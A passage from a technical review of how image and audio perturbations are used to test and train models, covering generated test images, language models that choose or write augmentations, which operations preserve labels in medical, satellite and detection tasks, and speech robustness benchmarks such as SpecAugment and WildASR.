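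The score is the share of a model's clean accuracy that remains on the altered images. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.3% to 30.6%, so its score is 40.1%. The next table compares this score with accuracy on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50 models trained in different ways.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Share of clean accuracy kept on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 40.1% |
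| Stylized-ImageNet | 45.2% | 40.1% |
| ANT | 50.4% | 40.1% |
| DeepAugment | 52.6% | 43.6% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 58.1% | 55.6% |

ANT, which trains on noise, gains eleven points on ImageNet-C but none on the generated images. AugMix's gains transfer much better, as they did to the dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues assembled. The pattern was similar with four other image generators, so it probably doesn't depend on VQGAN.

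Each model is tested on images made specifically against it, which greatly affects its score. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks kept 96% of its clean accuracy on images made against an ordinary network, but only 66% on images made against itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images could also serve as a fixed benchmark, but such a benchmark would tend to inflate the scores of models that differ from the one used to make it.

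The voting can distort results too. In one experiment with nine broad categories and larger steps, Zhang and colleagues found that the checker accepted only 48% of the altered primate images, against 77% to 96% for the other categories. The tested model kept 62% of its accuracy on primates and between 18% and 45% on the other categories. The checker probably recognised only the easy primates, which made the tested model look more robust on primates than it was. With much smaller steps, every image had at least one accepted version, and the model kept only 27% of its accuracy on primates.

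The checkers could also accept an image in which a person would no longer see the object. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the images look unnatural, because the program isn't designed to make them realistic. They mention that people could check the images instead, but their experiments rely on the pretrained models. The score therefore measures how far a model falls short of those models. It can't reveal a weakness that they share, because the program discards any image that most of them misclassify.

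The method is practical for testing a single model. Testing a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 14.6 hours on one graphics card, or 11.4 hours with a version that changes only a small part of the generator's internal code for each image.

### Diffusion models with human checks

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, make more realistic images. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) use one to create test images with graded severities, covering 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes. Six are weather or airborne dirt, such as snow, fog and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoons, tattoos and plush toys.

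For each class and change, they train a small set of adjustments to the diffusion model that pushes its output from, say, "dog" towards "dog in heavy snow". If θ stands for the model's original parameters, the adjusted ones are

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

where θ_LoRA is the learned adjustment and s sets its strength. At s = 0 the dog stands in ordinary surroundings, and as s rises the snow gets heavier. The adjustment is switched off for the first quarter of the steps, which largely determine the layout, so the dog stays roughly where it was.

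At high strengths the object can disappear from the image. Dünkel and colleagues compared two automatic filters for removing such images, using labels that people had given to a sample of the generated images. A filter based on CLIP alone removed 90% of the images that no longer showed the class, but also 36% of the good ones. The better filter combines four tests and removes any image that fails at least two. Two of the tests measure how well the image matches a text description, and the other two use CLIP and DINOv2 to measure how closely it resembles the unchanged version. This filter removed 88% of the bad images and only 12% of the good ones.

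Many of the good images CLIP removed were hard ones, so a ResNet-50 looked more robust on the images CLIP kept than on those people had checked. This is the same bias as with the primates, but here the human labels made it possible to measure and reduce it.

A separate user study found that about 1% of the images in the finished set of 192,168 do not show their class. These images are too few to matter when a model's accuracy falls by twenty points, but they could matter for small differences between models, especially if they are concentrated at the highest strengths.

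Testing at graded strengths revealed differences that an average would hide. When Dünkel and colleagues made images look more like paintings, an older vision transformer lost less accuracy than its competitors at low strength and more at high strength. With the cartoon style, many failures came suddenly at one strength, possibly because the classifiers began to predict "comic book", an ImageNet class. It is debatable whether that label is wrong for a cartoon of a dog, and filtering images only by whether they show a dog doesn't resolve this.

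Dünkel and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50, trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, on both their generated weather images and real photographs of bad weather. Its accuracy on generated rain, snow and fog stayed around 95% up to medium strength and then declined, but at every strength it was higher than on the real photographs. They attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality. The generated weather may also be milder. Either way, an evaluator could not use the generated images to estimate accuracy in real snow.

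The diffusion model may also change more than the evaluator asked for. If its training photographs of snowy scenes mostly show certain backgrounds, it may add those backgrounds along with the snow, and the tested model may then fail because of the background rather than the snow.

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, use diffusion to look for failures directly. Their method, HyNeA, first generates an image of a chosen class from random noise. It then trains a small auxiliary network, separately for every image, to steer the diffusion model. The training minimises the sum of two terms:

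$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert A - B \rVert_F + \mathrm{CE}(\hat y, t)$$

The first term is the pixel distance between the original image A and the new version B. The second term is small when the tested model's prediction ŷ is close to a chosen wrong class t. Given an image of a goldfish, the process might search for a nearly identical image that the model labels as a shark. The process doesn't need existing test images or a collection of known failures.

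Such images start without a trustworthy label. In the experiments with ImageNet classes and street scenes, the program accepts a starting image if the tested model recognises the requested class. It later counts any change in the prediction as a misclassification, even if the image has really changed from a goldfish to a shark. Weissl and colleagues therefore ask people to judge the results, and measure how many images keep their original class, how realistic the images look, how often the judges are unsure, and how well the judges agree.

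Suppose 100 generated images change a model's answer, and people decide that 70 still show the original class, 20 don't, and 10 are unclear. Only those 70 count as failures. Without the human judgements, a generator that destroys objects would look better at finding failures than one that preserves them.

Weissl and colleagues report that HyNeA finds 20% to 100% more relevant failures than two earlier generators in a similar running time, and that people rated its images up to 90% more realistic. However, realism ratings don't measure whether an image still matches its label, since a realistic image of a shark is a bad test image for "goldfish".

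Human checking also limits the size of the test. The main comparison used ten images per class for each method. Dünkel and colleagues instead used people to validate a filter, which allows a much larger test set but leaves some mistakes undetected.

### Language models that choose from a list

Language models can adapt a test to a particular use. In DeepBench, Koddenbrock and colleagues give GPT-4o a description of the setting and a list of 16 corruptions, each with a one-line explanation. The model returns a selection of corruptions for that setting, with reasons.

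They tried six settings, repeated each request ten times, and kept the corruptions that appeared in a majority of the responses. Brightness, contrast and rotation came up in all six settings. Other choices were more specific, such as clouds for satellite images and grid-like warping for factory products.

The ten runs are weak evidence of stability because Koddenbrock and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero. This makes the model produce its most likely output each time, so ten identical requests should get nearly identical answers. Describing the same hospital or factory in different words would have been a harder test.

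To check whether the choices made sense, they also listed corruptions that GPT-4o should always or never pick in a given setting. For example, it should pick rain for driving but not for medical scans, and it should never turn faces upside down. GPT-4o followed all the rules, but they cover only 38 of the 96 combinations of corruption and setting, and 18 of the 38 just require brightness, contrast and Gaussian noise in every setting. Because the rules are deliberately obvious, following them shows only that GPT-4o avoids absurd choices.

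Koddenbrock and colleagues then used the chosen corruptions to compare CLIP with ALIGN and SigLIP, two other models that match images to text. The corruption errors in the table use CLIP as the baseline.

| Setting and task | Clean accuracy: CLIP | Clean accuracy: ALIGN | Clean accuracy: SigLIP | Corruption error: ALIGN | Corruption error: SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: road users and vehicles | 74% | 86% | 80% | 105% | 109% |
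| Hand-held photos: dishes | 86% | 65% | 53% | 192% | 221% |
| Manufacturing: products | 80% | 80% | 71% | 116% | 116% |
| Medicine: type of scan | 97% | 71% | 59% | 264% | 342% |
| Faces: emotions | 60% | 65% | 58% | 120% | 114% |
| Satellite images: type of scene | 85% | 75% | 76% | 175% | 177% |

CLIP has the lowest corruption error in every setting. On medical, food and satellite images, it is also far more accurate on clean images, so its lower corruption error there partly reflects general accuracy. The driving result is better evidence of robustness, because CLIP is 12 points less accurate than ALIGN on clean images but still makes fewer errors on corrupted ones.

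CLIP comes first in every setting, so tailoring the corruptions did not change which of these three models to choose. The best of seven versions of CLIP varied between settings, but the images and tasks varied too, so the corruptions may not be the reason. The results for these versions also contradict one passage's claim that higher input resolution reduces robustness in every setting, because the higher-resolution version has 3% to 15% less corruption error than its counterpart.

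More importantly, none of these checks involves real failures. Koddenbrock and colleagues show that GPT-4o makes stable choices that seem sensible to them, but they don't show that factory cameras produce the chosen distortions or that these distortions make models fail in use. Researchers could test this with images that a deployed system got wrong. Tailoring the corruptions would be worthwhile if they predicted those failures better than a standard set such as ImageNet-C.

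Their framework also assumes that the chosen corruptions preserve the label.

### Language models that write the operations

A language model that writes code can create perturbations outside a predefined list. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) asked two small programming models, OlympicCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write programs that transform training images. The researchers compared the results with brute-force search, which tried 6,000 random combinations of one to three standard operations, and with four fixed approaches, including AutoAugment and RandAugment.

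Each programming model first wrote ten programs without fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on pairs of programs in which the second had produced a more accurate classifier than the first. The fine-tuned model wrote ten programs in each of 27 rounds, and they added the good ones to the training examples for the next round.

To rank the programs, the researchers trained a small classifier with each one for a single *epoch*, or pass through the training data. They then retrained the classifier for 20 epochs with each of the best programs, up to ten from each source. The table gives the accuracy with the best one.

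| Source of the program | Programs tried | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1 | 76.6% | 43.4% | 93.5% |
| AutoAugment | 1 | 75.4% | 41.8% | 94.8% |
| RandAugment | 1 | 71.5% | 39.7% | 88.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 80.4% | 48.1% | 94.7% |
| Brute-force search | 6,000 | 81.2% | 50.3% | 93.9% |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 87.3% | 54.4% | 94.2% |
| OlympicCoder, fine-tuned | 270 | 86.3% | 48.7% | 95.4% |
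| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10 | 81.4% | 58.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, fine-tuned | 270 | 88.8% | 49.1% | 95.9% |

A language model wrote the best program for every dataset. On CIFAR-10, its program reached 88.8%, compared with 81.2% for brute-force search. Evaluating ten programs from the models without fine-tuning took 7 to 18 minutes of GPU time, whereas the brute-force searches took 72 to 178 hours. The fine-tuned models save less time because their first training examples came from the brute-force search.

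The comparison is less favourable to brute force than it looks, because the one-epoch score often predicts accuracy after longer training poorly. Across the 43 CIFAR-10 programs that Shrestha and colleagues retrained, the rank correlation between the one-epoch score and accuracy after 20 epochs was −0.02. The correlation was 0.02 on CIFAR-100, 0.76 on house numbers, and 0.47 on CIFAR-10 with a different classifier.

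A strong augmentation slows learning at first but can improve accuracy later. The best of OlympicCoder's ten original programs scored only 47% on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, compared with 58% without augmentation, but OlympicCoder's best result after 20 epochs was 87.3%. Brute-force search kept only the ten programs with the highest early scores out of 6,000, so it probably discarded many that would have done well later. The untrained language models wrote only ten programs each, and none were discarded for a low early score.

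So the language models may have written better programs, or the brute-force search may have picked badly from its own. Shrestha and colleagues point out that retraining ten random brute-force programs would help separate these explanations, but they didn't do this. The fine-tuning results partly fit the second explanation. Fine-tuning on the early scores improved both models on house numbers, where the scores are informative, but made both worse on CIFAR-100, where they are not.

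Some of the winning programs' lead might also come from larger input images. All brute-force programs resize the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, but some of the examples used for fine-tuning resize them to 256, and the winning programs may have done the same.

Shrestha and colleagues ran every experiment with one random seed, so the small differences on house numbers may be due to chance. They also trained for only twenty epochs, and TrivialAugment reaches 80.4% on CIFAR-10 in their setup, compared with 97.5% with a larger network and much longer training. They tried each fixed method once but reported the best of up to ten attempts for the other sources.

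These results measure accuracy on clean images after training, so even better controls would not show whether the programs expose a model's weaknesses. To test that, an evaluator could ask a language model for programs that lower a trained model's accuracy, and separately check that the changed images still match their labels.

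## Which image perturbations carry over to other image tasks

Researchers developed most of the common image perturbations on photographs of everyday objects, where the answer is a single word such as "dog". In other tasks, the answer is a species, a disease or the position of an object. In these tasks, the same perturbation may change the correct answer, or remove the evidence for it without changing it.

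### What each operation does to the answer

Mirroring an image of a bird or flower doesn't change its species, but a mirrored digit may no longer be a digit. Cubuk and colleagues point out that horizontal flips help when training on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, but not on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Flipping a chest X-ray keeps the label "pneumonia" but swaps the left and right lungs and puts the heart on the wrong side, which is itself a rare condition. Satellite images and microscope slides have no fixed left and right, so flips are safe for most questions about them.

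Rotating an image by a few degrees is harmless for most tasks, but half a turn changes a 6 into a 9. Satellite images and microscope slides have no natural top, so they can be rotated by any angle. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) mentions software that works out which way up to display a photograph, a task where the rotation is what the software has to detect.

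Cropping is risky when the evidence for a label fills only a small part of the image. A tumour may occupy one corner of a slide, and a crop from the opposite corner then shows healthy tissue with the label "tumour". Resizing slides is also risky because it changes how large cell nuclei appear, and enlarged nuclei can be a sign of cancer.

Colour hardly matters for recognising digits, but it helps distinguish many species of birds and flowers. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that contrastive pretraining still routinely shifts hues and turns pictures grey. On microscope slides, stain strength varies between laboratories, so a model should ignore modest colour shifts. But a model reading Gram stains must distinguish purple from pink, because those colours identify the two groups of bacteria.

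Blur and noise hide fine detail but rarely make one object look like another. The acceptable severity therefore depends on the size of the features needed to determine the label. A large digit stays legible under a blur that would hide a hairline fracture in an X-ray. The X-ray's label would still be true of the patient, but nobody could determine it from the blurred image.

Masking, which blanks out part of the image, usually leaves enough of a flower to identify it, but in an aerial photograph it can cover an entire vehicle. Its effect also depends on the amount of training data. When Cubuk and colleagues trained a network on only 1,000 photographs of house numbers, masking with Cutout raised its error from 13.2% to 32.5%. With the full training set of about 600,000, Cutout lowered the error from 1.5% to 1.3%. Poor results from training with an operation therefore don't prove that it destroys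 the label.

### Operations that help one task and hurt another

Contrastive pretraining shows these conflicts clearly, because it trains a network to ignore whatever the operations change. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, pretrained three copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, one with crops and flips, one with colour changes and blur, and one with all of these. They froze the networks and fitted a simple model to their internal representations for each new task. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, for the others.

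| Task | All operations | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Flower species | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Facial landmarks (CelebA) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Body pose | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

For flowers, pretraining with colour changes and blur was no better than no pretraining. For locating points on a face in 300W, it was the best of the three kinds of pretraining, while pretraining with crops and flips did worse than an untrained network. Ericsson and Gouk conclude that colour and blur operations help with tasks about position, but the body-pose results give little support for this, because the two specialised networks performed almost equally and the network pretrained with all the perturbations did best.

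They recommend joining the representations of all three networks, which raises R² on 300W to 0.65 and keeps flower accuracy at 0.81. Some of the benefit comes just from using three networks. Three copies trained with the full set of operations reached 0.52 on 300W and came within 0.02 of the mixed set on the other two position tasks.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar conflict between recognizing objects and recognizing species. They pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, a standard contrastive method. Adding rotations and random textures to the usual operations lowered accuracy on those classes from 81.0% to 77.9%. But it raised accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of about a thousand species, from 36.2% to 39.5%, and on flowers with five training examples per class from 67.9% to 72.1%.

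The paper's method gives each operation a separate part of the representation that stays sensitive to it. The largest version reached 45.9% on iNaturalist. MoCo with the same extra layers reached 43.4%, so the separation accounts for about 2.5 points of the improvement.

The choice of operation also affected robustness. With rotations, their method scored 34.2% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles, compared with 29.2% for ordinary MoCo. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, it scored 42.7%, compared with 48.2% for MoCo. Random textures added three points on the corruptions but less than one on ObjectNet.

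### Reusing a searched policy

AutoAugment's search took a lot of computation, so Cubuk and colleagues tested whether one search could serve several datasets. They used the policy found on ImageNet to train networks from scratch on five smaller datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Error with default augmentation | Error with the ImageNet policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,040 | 6.7% | 4.6% |
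| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 3,060 | 19.4% | 13.1% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 3,680 | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Aircraft models | 6,667 | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Car models | 8,144 | 6.4% | 5.2% |

The policy consists mostly of colour changes, yet it helped on all five collections, including flowers. A network trained with labels can still use colour if the changes are mild or occasional, whereas contrastive pretraining directly rewards it for ignoring colour. All five collections are photographs of objects, like ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that the policy would work on X-rays. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the search, because Cubuk and colleagues compared the policy only with default augmentation. The later success of TrivialAugment suggests that a random mixture of operations might have done as well.

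A policy from less similar data helped less. The CIFAR-10 policy slightly improved accuracy on house numbers, but a policy searched on house numbers did better. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019) reports the same pattern, with an error on CIFAR-10 of 2.45% for policies learned on ImageNet and 1.90% for policies learned on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet policies still beat AutoAugment's 2.68%, so a good policy learned on other data can work better than a weaker one made for the task.

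### When the answer includes a position

An object detection model must name each object and draw a box around it. The boxes stay correct after a colour change, but they must move with the image when it is rotated or shifted. Zoph, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Data Augmentation Strategies for Object Detection*, therefore ran a separate search with 22 operations. Some change colours, some move the whole image and its boxes, and some change only the pixels inside a box, for example by sliding the object up or down.

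They searched with 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and then trained on the full collection. The score is mean average precision, which rewards finding the right objects and drawing accurate boxes around them.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Flips and rescaling only | 36.7 |
| Policy with colour operations | 37.5 |
| Policy with colour and geometric operations | 38.6 |
| Policy with all three kinds | 39.0 |

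Colour operations, which dominate AutoAugment's ImageNet policy, account for only 0.8 points of the 2.3-point gain on COCO. Rotation was the most common operation in the good policies. The final detection policy also raised the score on PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, by 2.7 points without a new search. This is good evidence that the policy transfers between detection datasets, although the VOC model had already been trained on COCO.

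Boxes can become inaccurate even when they are moved with the image. Zoph and colleagues report that boxes grow under rotation, because they must contain the whole rotated object. Suppose a ball fits exactly inside a box 100 pixels wide, and the picture turns by 45 degrees. A new upright box drawn around the corners of the old one is 141 pixels wide and has twice the area, but the ball is still 100 pixels wide. A detector's perfect box would cover only half of the recorded one. The looser boxes seem to have done little harm in training, but in a test they would lower the scores of accurate models.

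*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* applies the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions to detection and segmentation. Most of them leave objects in place, but elastic transformation shifts pixels, so the correct boxes and outlines should shift too. According to the paper, findings from classification may also not apply directly to these tasks, because their models have different designs and training objectives.

In *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that flips, shifts, blur and colour changes do little for small objects, and that erasing a patch can remove them entirely. They instead searched over ways to copy small objects and paste them elsewhere in the image. On DOTA, a collection of aerial photographs, this raised one detector's score on small objects from 0.402 to 0.485, compared with 0.461 for an earlier hand-tuned copy-and-paste method.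 That detector's score on large objects fell from 0.591 to 0.573, but a second detector's score on them rose.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Training with a perturbation can raise a model's average accuracy on a dataset while lowering its accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, found that random cropping lowered accuracy on some ImageNet classes by up to 20 points. The harm can also carry over to another task. In the same paper, adding random crops to a ResNet-50's ImageNet pretraining lowered its accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%.

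In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found that random cropping hurt about 12% of ImageNet classes. "Cassette player" lost 22 points and "maillot", a swimsuit, lost 21. They found no pattern in the names of the affected classes.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, examined the wrong answers models gave and found that some of the apparent accuracy loss from cropping came from ambiguous labels. For example, ImageNet has two nearly identical swimsuit classes, "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit", and cropping can make a model favour one of them. The 50 worst-affected classes lost 5 points on average with the original labels, but only 1 point with corrected labels that allow several right answers per image. For "barn spider", accuracy fell from 63% to 47% with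 the original labels, but strong cropping gave the highest accuracy with the corrected ones.

Some of the accuracy losses are real. A close crop of a car can show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". A model trained on such crops learns to label wheels "car", so its accuracy falls on the separate class "wheel". About 53% of the confusions behind the worst losses were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok. About 21% were between things that often appear together, 16% between practically identical classes, and 10% between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

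This also explains why switching off cropping for the affected classes, as Balestriero and colleagues had tried, made matters worse. It left pictures of wheels uncropped, but the model still trained on misleading crops of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the 50 classes, such as "car", that increasingly attracted wrong answers.

| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
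|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the affected classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for classes that attract errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last method recovers about half of the loss with almost no drop in the average. This gain may be slightly overstated, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the classes and crop strengths based on mistakes on the same validation images they used for scoring.

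Overlapping crops can't be the whole explanation either, because Balestriero and colleagues found that weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters that doesn't alter the images, also reduced accuracy in particular classes.

### CIFAR-10-Corners

Matching two crops of the same picture in contrastive pretraining makes sense only if the parts of the picture have something in common. A dog's head and tail, for example, both indicate a dog. But in a medical or satellite image, the important feature may be in one place and have little to do with the rest.

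Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, tested this idea with CIFAR-10-Corners, a version of CIFAR-10 in which the four quarters of each image are unrelated. They made it by replacing each 16-by-16-pixel corner of a 32-by-32-pixel image with the corresponding corner of another training image.

They pretrained one network on these images with the standard expert-designed operations (cropping and resizing, flips, blur, and changes in colour, brightness and contrast). They pretrained another with perturbations from a viewmaker, a network that learns to add limited changes to the pixels. To compare the two, they froze the networks, trained a simple classifier on each one's representations, and measured its accuracy on the original CIFAR-10.

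| Pretraining images | Expert operations | Learned perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10-Corners | 63.3% | 68.8% |

The expert operations scored 1.7 points higher than the viewmaker on ordinary pictures but 5.5 points lower on the mixed ones. One crop of a mixed picture might show part of a dog while another shows part of a ship, and training would still push their representations together. The viewmaker changes pixels in place, so both copies usually keep some content from all four quarters.

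The learned perturbations also lost almost 16 points, so they still depend on related parts, though less than the expert set does. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cropping, because the two sets differ in many other ways. Running the expert set without crops on the same images would have shown whether cropping caused the difference. It is still the most likely cause, because it is the only expert operation that unrelated corners should directly affect.

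Hand-built image perturbations carry over only in part to satellite images. *Multispectral Contrastive Learning with Viewmaker Networks* (Bayrooti, Goodman and Tamkin, 2023) used images with up to 13 bands of light, many invisible to people. The usual colour changes assume red, green and blue bands and don't apply directly to these images, so the hand-built sets used only crops, with or without flips. On EuroSAT, a dataset of European land use, learned perturbations reached 96.4%, against 90.9% for crops alone. They also did better than the hand-built sets on the other three multi-band datasets.

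On ordinary colour satellite photographs, however, the full expert set did better, 76.1% to 67.6%. That set included crops, so cropping does not inherently fail on satellite images. The hand-built sets for the multi-band images may have done worse mainly because they contained so few operations. Bayrooti and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate sets exist.

### Corruption sets for one field

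A generic corruption set can also leave out the damage that matters in a particular field. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built *MedMNIST-C*, a set of corruptions for twelve medical image datasets covering nine kinds of imaging. They matched the corruptions to each dataset's equipment, whereas DeepBench chooses from a general list. Tissue slides, for example, get air bubbles and stain deposits, which have no counterpart in ImageNet-C.

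Models trained with these corruptions were also more robust than models trained with widely used generic augmentation. This supports using knowledge of the field to design corruptions, although images from a new hospital would be a stronger test than corruptions the models were trained on.

In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) made many altered copies of each test image, found the direction in which the model's representation varied most between the copies, and removed that direction from the representation. For tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, they varied the stain colour, and accuracy rose from 62.3% to 70.2%. For artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, they had no specific nuisance to target, so they used general augmentation policies such as AutoAugment, and accuracy rose only from 41.8% to 43.6%.

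The value of the stain changes remains unclear, although that contrast seems to favour field-specific operations. Another method in the comparison reached 70.0% on the slides without any altered copies, and Liu and colleagues did not report results for generic operations on the slides. They list as a limitation that their method requires knowing in advance which features may safely vary.

### Large-scale pretraining

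Larger training collections reduce the need for hand-tuned augmentation. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) trained DINOv2, a leading method for learning from images without labels, using only crops without resizing. With enough data, its representations were as good as the best available. Colour changes and blur therefore seem to compensate for limited data more than they contribute anything essential. In the detection experiments by Zoph and colleagues, augmentation also helped less with more data. Their policy raised the score by more than 70% when the model had 5,000 training images, but by only about 6% on the full COCO collection.

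The reduced recipe kept cropping, so images with unrelated parts could still be a problem. A model that needs little augmentation in training still needs a valid test. The table below gives each operation's usual effect on the label, based on what each task requires and on experiments where available. Evaluators should also check samples at the severity they choose.

| Operation | Digits | Flower and bird species | Chest X-rays | Satellite images | Microscope slides |
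|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Breaks many digits | Safe | Keeps most diseases, changes left and right | Safe | Safe |
| Rotation | Small angles only | Safe | Keeps most diseases, but large angles are unrealistic | Safe | Safe |
| Crop and resize | Safe if the whole digit remains | Safe if the distinctive parts remain | Can remove the disease | Safe for land use, can remove small objects | Can remove a tumour or change apparent cell size |
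| Colour change | Safe | Can change the species | Mild brightness and contrast changes only | Mild on colour photographs, unsuitable for mixed bands | Mild stain changes only, and none if colour is the answer |
| Blur | Safe while legible | Mild only | Can hide fine fractures | Safe for land use, can hide vehicles | Can hide cell detail |
| Noise | Safe while legible | Usually safe | Can hide faint signs | Safe for land use, can hide vehicles | Can hide cell detail |
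| Masking | Small patches only | Usually safe | Can cover the disease | Can cover whole objects | Can cover a tumour |

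## What works on sound and sensor data

A spectrogram is a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right, pitch runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows how loud each pitch is at each moment. A program can apply any image operation to it, but the result also has to make sense as a sound.

Flipping a spectrogram of the spoken word "stop" horizontally reverses time, so the sounds come in the order of "pots". A vertical flip swaps high and low pitch. This moves the hiss of the "s" to the bottom and the deep tones of the vowel to the top, leaving no recognisable word. Rotation mixes time with pitch. A steady whistle appears as a horizontal line and a click as a vertical one, so a quarter turn changes a whistle into a click, and even a slight turn makes a steady note slide up or down.

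Changing an image's hue has no counterpart in a spectrogram, because each point holds a single number and the colours only display it. On the usual logarithmic scale, brightening the whole spectrogram makes the recording louder. Moving it sideways shifts the sound in time, and moving it up raises the pitch. A spoken "stop" is still "stop" at a slightly higher pitch, but raising the pitch changes the answer if the task is to name a musical note.

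Masking and noise still make sense for spectrograms. Blanking out a vertical strip silences a moment, as a dropped connection would, and blanking out a horizontal strip removes a range of pitches, as a poor telephone line does. Added noise resembles the sound of a fan or traffic.

### Speech

*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019), the best-known augmentation for speech recognition, masks parts of the spectrogram. It treats the spectrogram as an image and adapts Cutout, which blanks out a square. For each recording, the program picks a mask's width at random, then its position. In the basic version, a frequency mask covers up to 27 of the 80 frequency bands, and a time mask covers up to 100 consecutive time steps. The program fills both with the spectrogram's average value. A third operation, time warping, stretches one part of the recording and squeezes the rest.

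The usual score is the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The table shows this rate for one network on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

| Operations used in training | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 13.4% |
| All three | 10.0% |
| All except time warping | 10.1% |
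| All except frequency masks | 11.0% |
| All except time masks | 10.9% |

Time warping, the most geometric of the three, took the most computation and helped the least. Some later projects, such as *MultiMed-ST* (2025), which translates medical speech, leave it out. With two masks of each kind and longer training, a larger network's error fell from 12.9% to 7.7%. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) makes the time masks depend on the length of the recording, since a mask of fixed size could cover most of a short one.

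A time mask can silence a whole word, leaving a test's correct transcript with a word that nobody can hear. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) deliberately silences 10%, 20% or 30% of each recording to make speech recognisers built on language models rely on what they have learned about language. The error rate therefore depends on how well they predict missing words as well as how well they recognise audible ones.

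When a perturbation is severe enough, the right response changes. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about recordings, masks between 20% and 100% of the sound. It also adds noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 decibels, where the recording has 100 times the power of the noise, down to −20 decibels, where the noise has 100 times the power of the recording. It treats a refusal to answer as the desired response at full masking and at −20 decibels.

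*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) contains 114 test scenarios, including background noise, echo, changes of speed and pitch, accents, and real recordings of meetings and dinner parties. Like Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, it adjusts for difficulty, but it does so by dividing a model's increase in error by the estimated drop in sound quality. The estimate comes from programs that predict human ratings. The score therefore doesn't depend on an old baseline model, but it does depend on how accurately those programs predict listeners' ratings.

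OpenAI's Whisper came first among the English models in this test, although it was tenth on a public speech-recognition leaderboard at the time. NVIDIA's Canary, which led the leaderboard, came fifth and was much more sensitive than Whisper to echo and to changes in speed and pitch. Whisper's developers had used no augmentation except SpecAugment, so Shah and colleagues suggest that its varied training recordings made it robust.

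Noise is the easiest image perturbation to apply to sound, but moderate noise is a weak test of good speech recognisers. Whisper's adjusted increase in error was 3.1 for background noise and 40.9 for distant microphones at real social gatherings. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that noise at 10 decibels barely affected the overall error rate, while strong reverberation raised it for some models.

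A newer benchmark, WildASR, concentrates on damage that voice assistants meet in use. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, took real speech in four languages and applied five operations that leave the transcript unchanged:

- reverberation, with echoes that take 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds to fade;
- a microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres from the speaker;
- compression by a landline or mobile telephone system;
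- three or five short bursts of noise inserted between pieces of speech;
- clipping, which flattens the loudest parts as an overloaded microphone does.

The table gives average error rates for seven speech recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Transcribe. The Japanese figures are character error rates instead of word error rates.

| Perturbation | English, read aloud | English, conversation | Japanese, read aloud | Japanese, conversation |
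|---|---|---|---|---|
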